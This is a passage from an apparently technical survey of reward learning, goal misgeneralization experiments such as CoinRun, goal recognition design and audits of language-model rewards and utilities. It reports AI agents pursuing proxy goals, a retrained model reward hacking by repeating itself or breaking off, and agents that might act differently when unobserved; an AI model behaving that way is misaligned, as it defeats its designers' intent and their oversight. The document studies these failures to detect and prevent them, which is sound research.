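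Skalse and Abate also show that none of the three models is robust to wrong dynamics or a wrong discount factor if the learned reward must have exactly the right optimal policies. The discount factor matters when a designer uses distance to measure values. When the coin is 11 steps away and the exit 4, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers from a run to the exit that the exit is worth at least 0.48 times as much as the coin. If the person's discount factor is really 0.8, she will head for the exit even if it is worth only 0.21 times as much. When the coin and the exit are equally far away, her discount factor makes no difference, but her choice reveals only which one she prefers.

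Correcting the discount rate may not be enough, because people may not discount at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that many behavioural studies suggest hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls with delay, describes people better.

### Do small errors stay small?

In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct dynamics and discount factors would lead to a nearly correct reward. Testing such claims requires a measure of how much two rewards differ. Comparing their values directly doesn't work, because rescaling a reward changes its values without changing the behaviour it favours, and two rewards with tiny values can be almost equal numerically but favour opposite behaviour.

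To compare two rewards, Skalse and Abate therefore remove the differences that never affect how policies rank in the given environment, rescale what is left of each reward to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. This measure is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. Using it, they found that very mild errors in the model of the human can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

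Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, but they first showed how badly inference can fail. For any data set in an environment with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose intended reward is far from the one it infers. They do this by making the person unusually likely to take the exact actions in the data set, though real people have no reason to favour those actions.

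They then prove that under a smoothness condition, the average squared error in the reward parameters is at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)$$

where π* is the person's real policy and π̃ the assumed one, both under the true reward. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged here over the states she visits. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of her actions depends on the reward. The condition roughly means that raising the value of the coin never makes her less likely to choose it. It fails in some simple navigation problems.

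In the coin maze, suppose the learner has to infer how much more the coin is worth than the exit, and the true difference is 1. The careless person's behavior has a divergence of 0.22 from the assumed policy, and the learner infers a difference of 0.25. For the person with the habit, the divergence is 0.65 and the inferred difference is −0.20. The error grows with the divergence, as the bound suggests, but in the second case it is large enough to make the robot go to the exit instead of the coin. A designer who knows only that the model is fairly accurate doesn't know whether the error in a new maze will be large enough to change the robot's choice.

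The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that when people have false beliefs about the dynamics, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the false belief. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the constant of proportionality is 1,000, so the bound allows a divergence of up to 10 for a belief that is off by only 0.01.

Their experiments are more encouraging than these constants, because small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. To test this with human data, they trained a policy to imitate the ten Lunar Lander players and gave the learner a model that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The error in the reward fell steadily as the share of the human policy rose. But researchers who don't already have an accurate model of human behavior can't mix one in, so improving their model may not reduce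 the error as steadily.

The two groups also asked different questions. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to find one number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a pad. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward, which leaves many more ways to go wrong. They also object that Hong and colleagues measure distance number by number and assume that exactly one reward fits the data best. The hopeful result is therefore most relevant when a designer has already narrowed the reward down to a few unknowns.

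Choosing environments well can also limit the damage from human error. Such error can leave a shortfall under the learned reward that more data will not remove, and in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee, a small angle between two environments magnifies that shortfall. The same mistake could therefore do far more harm with a nearly degenerate pair of buildings than with the working door and the locked door.

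### What a guarantee allows for

When the learner's model of the person is wrong, Villin and colleagues' bound has an extra term that more demonstrations do not reduce. In effect, the robot can end up about as good as the person, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be better. The proof assumes that a slightly different reward, the same in every environment, would explain the person's behaviour perfectly.

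If the learner's only error is assuming the wrong β, the substitute is the intended reward multiplied by the ratio of the true β to the assumed one. The limit on the extra term is proportional to the square of the difference between that ratio and 1. If the learner assumes a β of 2, that square is 0.25 for a person whose β is 1 and 0.56 for a person whose β is 0.5.

The substitute has to be very close to the intended reward, however. With features of length at most 1, runs of H steps and an assumed rationality of β, the distance must be no more than

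$$\frac{1}{\beta H (H+1)}$$

This is about 0.009 for ten-step runs with β = 1, and about 0.000005 for the 100-step runs with β = 20 that Villin and colleagues used in their experiments. As with their warm-up, the method may well tolerate more than the proof guarantees.

The requirement that one substitute reward work in every environment is more serious. Someone who understands familiar mazes but misreads new ones acts as if they want the coin in the familiar mazes and the exit in the new ones. No single reward near the intended one explains both behaviors, so the guarantee does not cover the mistakes that new environments are most likely to cause.

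### Mistakes that the learner understands

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that irrational behaviour sometimes hinders reward inference and sometimes helps it, provided the learner correctly models the kind of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may stop for a small reward that a perfect planner would walk past, which reveals that she values it.

They then used randomly generated environments and a simulated car to compare a learner that had the right model of each irrationality with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. The harm from assuming the wrong model was much greater than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. In one of their grids, a person who can look only four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom because she doesn't see the one at the top. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational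 infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

The coin maze shows the same pattern. Suppose the learner knows that the person has a β of 0.5 and follows her old habit on 36% of runs. Someone who wants the coin then reaches it 40% of the time, and someone who wants the exit reaches the coin 24% of the time. A run to the coin is therefore stronger evidence for R1 than a run to the exit is for R2. If she wants the coin, the log-odds move toward R1 by 0.06 per run on average, compared with 0.12 without the habit. The habit halves the speed of learning, but the learner reaches the wrong answer only if it doesn't know about the habit.

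A designer who knows about a bias can also design the environment so that the bias doesn't distort the person's choices. For a person who looks only four steps ahead, the coin and the exit should both lie within four steps of a junction. This rules out the maze with the coin 11 steps away, so the designer needs another way to reveal the relative value of the two, such as adding a puddle to one path.

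The learner still needs a source for the 40% and 24% figures. One way to get them is to tell people what to fetch. If someone told to bring back the coin does so on 40% of runs, the designer has measured the maze's effect directly, because the goal is known. This method makes another normative assumption, that people make the same mistakes for an assigned goal as for their own. Someone following instructions may look around more carefully than someone on her usual walk.

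Learning a general model of bias from data is harder. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour and the reward in two separate steps. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they concluded that this approach has significant practical challenges.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

A learner can sometimes detect that its model is bad without knowing what is wrong with it. Suppose the person with the habit reaches the coin on 20 of 50 runs. A learner with β = 2 then prefers R2 at odds of 485 million to 1. But if R2 were true, about 44 of the runs should have ended at the exit, and only 30 did, which is six standard deviations too few. R1 fits even worse. More data makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer, but also makes it easier to see that neither candidate fits.

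Fitting β to the data removes most of the false confidence. R2 fits best with β = 0.4, and R1 with β = 0, which means random choice. When each reward has its best β, the odds favor R2 by only about 3 to 1. The learner still favors the wrong reward, but the odds are now close enough to justify asking for more evidence. ED-BIRL can already infer β, but a single value for all mazes would not describe someone who makes many more mistakes in new mazes than in familiar ones.

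When a person misunderstands the environment in the same way on every run, her demonstrations don't reveal the mistake. If she wants the coin but always misses the side passage that leads to it, she behaves exactly like someone who wants the exit. The designer then needs another kind of evidence, such as a preference query that shows a run to the coin next to a run to the exit. The person can answer it without finding the passage herself.

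The learner should check whether the two kinds of evidence agree before combining them. If it only multiplies the probabilities, three answers in favour of the coin add 6 to the log-odds, and the 50 runs subtract 20. The total doesn't show that her answers contradict her behaviour. Comparisons can also be wrong, because a person may judge only what a short clip shows or misunderstand the question. If the answers and the behaviour conflict, the designer knows that one of them is misleading, but not which one.

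### Choosing mazes that people can read

The selection rule can account for human error by subtracting a penalty from the score of each unfamiliar maze, much as ReQueST favours realistic situations. But if the penalty is too high, the rule will select the original maze, where nobody gets confused but the learner finds out nothing. The penalty is most useful for choosing between mazes that all distinguish the candidate rewards. For example, moving the coin to a passage in plain view is better than hiding it behind a new door.

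A more principled option is to include the chance of a misreading in the model of the person, which lowers the calculated information gain without a separate penalty. A learner that assumes β = 2 and no habit calculates an expected gain of 0.47 bits from one run in the separated maze, but the run provides only 0.02 bits with the true β of 0.5 and the habit. A less extreme maze that people understand could easily provide more information.

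The designer can tolerate some misreadings. If confused runs always end at the exit, a learner that ignores the confusion still drifts in the right direction as long as fewer than 20% of the careless person's runs are confused, or fewer than 43% for a person with β = 2. The designer therefore has much more room to experiment when demonstrators are careful.

The simulated experts in the studies by Kleine Buening and colleagues and by Villin and colleagues knew every new maze perfectly, so researchers still need to measure how often selected environments confuse people. A person can misread even a solvable maze, and unsolvable ones may confuse them more.

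The Lunar Lander data are suggestive, but they come from only ten people, and the pad's positions were not chosen by a selection rule. A direct test would assign the same people goals in both selected and random mazes and count how often they reached the right item in each type. If the selected mazes lowered that rate only slightly, their extra information would probably be worth the extra mistakes. If the rate fell below half, a learner that didn't account for this would do better with the random mazes.

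## Whether identifying the reward gives an agent that pursues it

Suppose a designer has allowed for people's mistakes and is now certain that the person wants the coin. She still has to build an agent that fetches it. In a small maze this is easy, because a planner can compute the best route under R1 exactly. In larger tasks she usually has to train a neural network by reinforcement learning, and the network may learn to pursue something other than the coin.

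Even if the evidence rules out every reward except the intended one, a policy trained on the intended reward may not keep pursuing it in new situations.

### Evidence that training hardly uses

Suppose the designer trains an agent on R1 in 1,000 mazes. In 999 of them the coin lies at the exit, and in one it lies in the side passage. That one maze is enough to identify the correct reward, because a run that ends at the exit there earns nothing, and a Bayesian learner that saw this would rule out R2. But training adjusts a policy to raise its average reward, and an agent that always walks to the exit already collects 99.9% of the reward available. If training stops once the agent is within 0.5% of the best score, it could produce either an agent that goes to the coin or one that always walks to the exit. The agent may also never try the side passage in the one maze where the coin is there,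 and then training has no successful run in that maze to reinforce.

If no training maze separates the two rewards, longer training can't help either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal version of this as a lemma. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every optimal policy for one is very bad for the other. If the training process can return any capable agent that behaves optimally in training, it can return one with the wrong objective. The lemma shows only that this can happen. How likely it is depends on which policies the training process tends to find.

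Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are easier to learn because they use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In one of their experiments, an agent in a maze earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

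It can also matter when training stops. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so slow that chopping faster always increased its reward. By the time its reward first peaked, it was chopping even the last few trees, and it soon felled nearly all of them. It learned to leave enough standing only after a long period with almost no reward. A designer who stopped training at the first peak would have kept an agent that cuts down the trees it needs for future reward.

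### The CoinRun experiments

The best-known test of this problem uses the video game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past deadly obstacles to reach the coin. A program can generate as many levels as researchers need.

Langosco and colleagues (ICML 2022) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which a coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

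The share of coins an agent gets is hard to interpret, because an agent that only runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this, so they did not behave exactly as if the coin were invisible.

Later replications suggest that the coin makes little difference to what the agent does. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues report that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy that chose at random between moving right and jumping or dropping to the right got it in 55.50%. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

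Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. With a share of 2%, the agents pursued the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. But 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000, whereas a single level with a randomly placed coin is enough to show which of the two rewards is correct.

The variation does not have to cover every position. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to get it wherever it was. But in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the corner where the cheese had usually been. So a designer can't assume that the amount of variation that worked in one task will be enough in another.

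Even the two parts of a single CoinRun agent learned different goals. During training, a critic that estimates future reward guides an actor that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, away from the places the critic valued most. So an actor might pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the correct values.

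### Correct rewards and wrong goals

The reward for the coin was correct, so CoinRun differs from cases where an engineer writes a bad reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls those cases goal misspecification and still uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization.

In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the training rewards did distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. An agent in a grid world gained 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Collecting a shield earned nothing, but the shield destroyed the next monster to touch the agent. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

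The agent had received rewards for apples in training and never for shields. But overvaluing shields reduced its reward very little in such short episodes, so training barely corrected this. An agent trained on 100-step episodes also encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

The same kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about arithmetic. In each one, the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then gave the answer. When the expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was. The written instructions were to answer once it knew all the values, which covered this case, but every example included a question and Gopher followed the examples.

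Shah and colleagues built many of their examples to produce the failure. The examples therefore show that a correct reward is not always enough, but they give little idea of how often it fails in ordinary training.

### Goals left over from earlier training

In a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined which goals agents adopt when the reward is consistent with several. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents had one goal object, such as a red cross, and the rest learned a second one afterwards. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

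The agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test. After training an agent to reach a yellow line, they gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both studies used convolutional networks, a standard type for images, so the type of network alone is not enough to predict which cue an agent will follow.

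Goals from the first stage also persisted through the second, even when the new goal object shared no feature with the old one. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would thus learn relatively little about black. The order of the two stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

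If a designer discovers the intended reward only after training an agent to reach the exit, a second round of training on the coin may leave the agent with some attraction to exits. The effect may be weaker in practice, because Brown and Young's second-stage mazes in this analysis contained only the new object, so the agent was not penalised for pursuing the old goal. Training in mazes that contain both the coin and a separate exit would at least penalise an agent for choosing the exit.

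### Several hypotheses and a few labels

A designer can also keep several hypotheses during training and ask a person to choose between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents such a method, DivDis, for classifying images and text. Suppose every training photo of a cow has grass in the background and every photo of a camel has sand. A classifier could label them all correctly using either the animal or the background. One labelled photo of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is correct, but only if the learner has trained both.

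DivDis trains one network with several heads, each of which makes its own predictions. It needs labelled training data and a set of unlabelled examples in which the cues come apart, such as photos that include cows in deserts. If f_i is the prediction of head i, training minimises

$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

The first term trains every head to fit the labelled data. The second penalises mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples, which pushes the heads to use different features. Rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head could use the same feature as another head and always predict the opposite label. The third discourages a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled examples the same label.

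After training, DivDis finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. DivDis then keeps the head that gets most of them right. In the experiments, this usually took 16 labels for two heads. On one task, where each image joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or truck, one label was enough.

In one test, all the waterbirds in the training photos were on water and all the landbirds were on land. The table shows the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

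| Method with two classifiers | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with the better member chosen by labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The labels hardly helped the ordinary ensemble because both of its members had learned much the same thing. A few labels can select a good hypothesis only if training has produced one, just as no environment can recover a reward that is missing from the candidates. With the right hypothesis available, DivDis needed only four labels to beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

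DivDis doesn't always outperform other methods. When researchers tuned each method for worst-group accuracy on the standard version of a face-classification task, DivDis reached 55.0% and the best alternative reached 81.1%. The method also depends on its unlabelled examples. In the coin maze, it could show that the two cues are different only if the designer had already built some mazes with the coin away from the exit.

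### One choice between two images

The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) applies a similar idea to CoinRun. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. It mainly moved right and saved images from the first 50 steps of each level.

ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two possible reward functions, one for the end of the level and one for the coin. A person can choose between them by comparing one high-scoring image for each, which takes a single bit of feedback. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

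| Agent | Human choice on the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| ACE, using the average of both rewards | None | 65.42% |
| ACE, using the chosen reward | One | 71.70% |

The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which is good evidence that it had adopted the new goal. In the same situation, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the overall score does not show how many of those failures came from poor skill.

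The comparison is also uneven, because only the ACE agent practised on levels with randomly placed coins. Giving the standard agent the same practice, with a reward for reaching the end, would have shown how much the practice alone contributed. ACE is proprietary and its developers ran the test themselves, so other researchers would find it hard to check the result.

### Making the rare levels common

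When the designer already knows the reward, she can instead concentrate training on the levels where the agent fails. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that maximising average reward can produce the wrong goal if separating levels are rare enough. They also prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε in any mix of the levels. In their grid mazes, domain randomisation failed until separating levels made up about 10% of training in two tasks and 1% in a third. Methods that repeatedly trained on high-regret levels usually worked with smaller shares, but failed when those levels were too rare to find or when the methods estimated regret badly.

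Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method resembles Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule, which also picks the environment with the highest regret. But Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the reward as unknown, and their regret comes from disagreement between candidate rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure how far an agent falls short under a single reward, which they assume is reliable even in the separating levels. If an engineer wanted the agent to get the coin but wrote a reward for reaching the exit, their method would look for mazes where the agent misses the exit, then train it to walk past the coin more reliably. A designer who isn't sure of the reward therefore has to settle it before using this method.

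### Training a new policy in each environment

A designer who has learned the reward could also train a new policy from scratch whenever the environment changes, instead of relying on one policy to generalise. If the coin is in the side passage of the new maze, the coin and the exit are in different places in every training run, and the new policy has no earlier goal to carry over. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained new policies in this way when they tested their learned rewards on altered robots.

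The most obvious drawback of training a new policy is the computation required. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so a run for each of 100 new environments would take about 3,000 hours. The second stage of training in ACE used only a two-thousandth as many steps as the first, but it started from an agent that already knew how to play, so goals from its earlier training could still be a problem. A new policy also needs to practise in a good simulator or somewhere its early mistakes do no harm.

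An agent that pursues a learned reward depends on that reward being correct in situations where nobody has checked it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward networks that closely matched the true reward in their training environment but relied on the wrong features. The learned reward still led to a good policy in one altered environment, but in another it would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, giving a true return of zero.

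An agent that behaves well during reward learning can hide this problem. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from simulated preferences between clips of an agent's behaviour, while training that agent on the reward learned so far. They then froze the reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. On a simulated running robot, training the original agent for longer improved its performance but made the new agents perform worse.

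McKinney and colleagues suspect that this happened because the well-trained agent produced mostly good clips, so the reward was learned from few examples of the clumsy behaviour that every new agent starts with. The effect did not clearly appear in their small grid environments, so it may depend on the task.

In one of those grids, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes greatly overestimated the value of squares there. Some new agents went to those squares and earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, the overestimates shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original one.

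Retraining can work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards, starting from different random values, and got near-optimal results in traffic, glucose and pandemic simulations. Longer training eventually spoiled the glucose results, so they suggest training for the same number of steps as during the repair. That advice is hard to apply in a new environment, which may need longer training.

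Before relying on a learned reward, a designer can check for these failures by training several new agents on it from scratch in environments where she already knows what good behaviour looks like. If some of them behave badly, she needs more evidence about the reward in the situations they reached. Ordinary demonstrations may not supply it, because a competent person rarely gets into the situations where an untrained agent starts. She could ask for demonstrations that start in those situations, or show people clips of the new agents' mistakes and ask which are worse.

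## Reading an agent's goal from its behaviour in constructed environments

A designer can't assume that a trained agent's goal matches the reward she used to train it. She can try to infer the goal by choosing environments and watching what the agent does in them, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. This resembles reward learning from a person, but she can run a software agent thousands of times, whereas a person would get tired.

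The problem of reading an agent's goal from its behaviour is easiest to define for agents that plan routes in a small, fully known environment. It is much harder to define for language models, because nobody has a complete list of the goals they might have.

### How long a goal can stay hidden

Goal recognition means working out, from an agent's actions so far, which of several known goals it is heading for. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) posed the problem of how to change an environment in advance so that any agent acting in it reveals its goal early. Their example is an airport, where security staff want to know as soon as possible whether a passenger is heading for the domestic or the international gates.

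The hall is a grid, five squares wide and five deep. The passenger enters in the middle of the near wall. The domestic gate is in the far left corner and the international gate in the far right corner. Each is six steps away, four forward and two sideways, and she can take those steps in any order. If she walks straight ahead for four steps, she is still on a shortest path to both gates, and an observer can't tell where she is going until she turns at the far wall.

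Keren and colleagues call a sequence of actions non-distinctive if it could be the start of an optimal path to two different goals. The worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) of an environment is the length of the longest such sequence:

$$\mathrm{wcd} = \max\{\,|\pi| : \pi \text{ begins an optimal path to each of two goals}\,\}$$

In the open hall the wcd is 4, and a lower value is better. If the staff put a single barrier directly in front of the entrance, the passenger has to step left or right first. A step to the left leaves the domestic gate five steps away and the international gate seven, so nobody taking a shortest path to the international gate would step left. The wcd falls to 0 because the first step now reveals the goal. Both gates are still six steps from the entrance, so passengers walk no further than before.

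Regret and information gain would each be the same for both halls if the learner saw complete runs by a perfect planner, because every run ends at one gate or the other. The wcd also depends on when the evidence arrives. Early evidence matters to an observer who may need to step in, for example when a disabled resident of a smart home approaches a hot oven. If the goals coincide, as when the coin lies on the exit, the wcd is the length of the whole run.

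### Searching for a better layout

Computing the wcd directly would mean comparing all the optimal paths to all the goals. Keren and colleagues instead have a planning program find paths for two imaginary agents with different goals. The program minimises the total number of steps, with a small deduction for every step the agents take together. The best joint plan therefore keeps them together for as long as possible, and the length of the shared part is the wcd for that pair of goals. The deduction must be too small to make a detour worthwhile. In the airport it has to be less than a sixth of a step, since two agents can share at most six steps. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result. On grid navigation problems, this was about fifty times faster than searching through the paths.

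To improve a layout, the method tries forbidding single moves, then pairs of moves and so on, and rejects any change that makes a goal harder to reach. It can skip most of the possibilities by trying only moves on the two paths that determine the current wcd. Forbidding a move that lies on neither path would leave both intact, so the wcd couldn't fall. The table shows the method's results with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

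| Type of problem | Finished without skipping | Finished with skipping | Problems improved, with skipping | Average reduction in wcd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 9% | 95% | 21% | 3.45 |
| A second set of grids | 44% | 85% | 47% | 3.36 |
| Logistics | 22% | 86% | 14% | 3.46 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 11% | 63% | 9% | 1 |

When the search found an improvement, it was often large and required forbidding very few moves. But in most problems the search found none, even when it ran to completion. The rule that closing a passage must not lengthen anyone's route is strict, and some pairs of goals share the first part of every short path. A designer who accepts slightly longer routes would have more changes to choose from.

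### Detours and blind spots

The single barrier works only for passengers who take a shortest path. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) also allows detours up to a fixed limit. Suppose a passenger may walk two extra steps. She can then go one step left, four forward and one right, which brings her to the middle of the far wall after six steps, with two steps left to reach either gate. The wcd is 6, the same as without the barrier. Three barriers reduce it to 0. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) replaces the fixed limit with models of how an agent behaves, such as an agent whose discounting of later rewards changes over time.

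An observer may also miss some of the agent's steps. If the hall has no sensors near the entrance, a passenger can take one step unseen, so the barrier alone leaves a wcd of 1. Keren and colleagues bring it back to 0 with one extra sensor. When the sensors report only which zone a passenger is in, she may almost reach her gate before the record shows which one she wanted. The designer can therefore improve the observations as well as the layout, using the same kind of search for both. Skipping is safe as long as no permitted change can create a new ambiguous path, as opening a new passage could.

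All of this assumes a keyhole setting, in which the recognition process has no effect on the agent's behaviour. But because the wcd covers every path within the detour limit, the guarantee also holds for a passenger who deliberately picks the most ambiguous one. It does not hold if she is willing to walk further than the limit, or if she would head for a different gate when nobody was watching.

### Goals and habits in language models

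A language model's environment is the text it receives, including any files and tool results, and a designer can write almost anything there. It is less clear what goal she would be looking for, because the model may not pursue any one outcome across different prompts, and much of its behaviour may be habit.

A habit here is a fixed response to some feature of the situation. An agent has a goal to the extent that it brings about the same outcome by different means when the situation changes. To tell the two apart, the designer has to create a situation where the usual response no longer produces the usual outcome, as moving the coin does.

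### Recovering a reward from a model's text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested inverse reinforcement learning on language models whose training reward they knew. They trained two small models to produce less toxic text with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward that stands in for human judgements. A toxicity classifier supplied this reward. For each model, the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm then compared non-toxic text from the trained version with toxic text from the original. It treated the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the original model's internal representation of a text, and searched for weights that scored the trained version's text higher by a clear margin.

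In the best runs, the recovered rewards correctly classified 84.15% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the 70-million-parameter model and 88.52% for the 410-million-parameter model. Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on these rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 12.38% to 6.15%, close to the 6.71% reached with the original reward. For the larger model, the original reward had lowered this probability only from 23.65% to 22.16%, so matching that result is weaker evidence.

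These results show that the text contained enough information to recover a useful toxicity score, but not that low toxicity was all the trained model had learned to produce. The learner saw pairs that differed in toxicity, so it was bound to find a reward related to toxicity. If the trained model had also become blander, a reward for blandness would have fitted many of the same pairs, just as a reward for reaching the exit fits every run in the original coin maze. To tell the two rewards apart, an auditor would need pairs in which bland text is toxic or lively text is harmless.

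The recovered rewards also differed from one another. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 of them during training for the smaller model. Eight sorted sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text. The researchers consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. It is less helpful in an audit, which aims to identify the reward that the model's behaviour follows.

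Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a posterior over rewards instead of a single estimate. They treat a prompt as a state and the model's whole reply as one action, so there are no dynamics to consider. The likelihood is the softmax formula for preference queries, with the trained model's reply treated as preferred to the original model's. They divide the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

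On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the posterior narrowed in every round. Bou and colleagues then trained new models on the average reward after each round. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the designer wanted. The new model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off mid-sentence. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did. More recently, *IR$^3$* (2026) uses a contrastive form of inverse reinforcement learning to detect reward hacking.

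A narrow posterior can still be wrong, as it was for the learner that watched fifty runs by a person with a habit. Bou and colleagues could check their answer against the classifier, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model couldn't. They also report that the uncertainty of the inferred reward rises with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. That would help an auditor spot prompts where the reward is unreliable. But much of the correlation follows from the method, because the variance of a weighted sum of features with uncertain weights grows as the features move away from their average.

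Neither study chose prompts to distinguish between the remaining candidate rewards. In a small demonstration, Joselowitz and colleagues found that toxic examples improved the recovered reward, but adding non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones made it worse. They suggest that a few informative negative examples may be more useful than many similar positive ones. An auditor with a posterior like the one Bou and colleagues compute could pick the prompts on which the likely rewards differ most.

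### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

An auditor can also ask a model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". From the answers they fitted a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how highly the model ranks it. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. To predict a choice between x and y, the method divides the gap between their means by the combined spread:

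$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The model should then choose x with probability Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This probability is 50% when the means are equal and 84% when z is 1. To reduce the number of questions needed, the method selects pairs that are likely to be informative. With the same number of questions, it predicted answers more accurately than random selection did.

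Larger models gave more consistent answers. A preference cycle occurs when a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

A model could give coherent answers by imitating a coherent person, so coherence alone doesn't show that it has goals. In the same study, Mazeika and colleagues had a Llama model answer as various American politicians and used the same kind of utilities to compare their political positions. The fitted utilities may therefore describe a role that the prompt suggests, which could change with a different prompt. Larger models also had utilities more similar to each other's, which Mazeika and colleagues think probably comes from overlapping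 training data.

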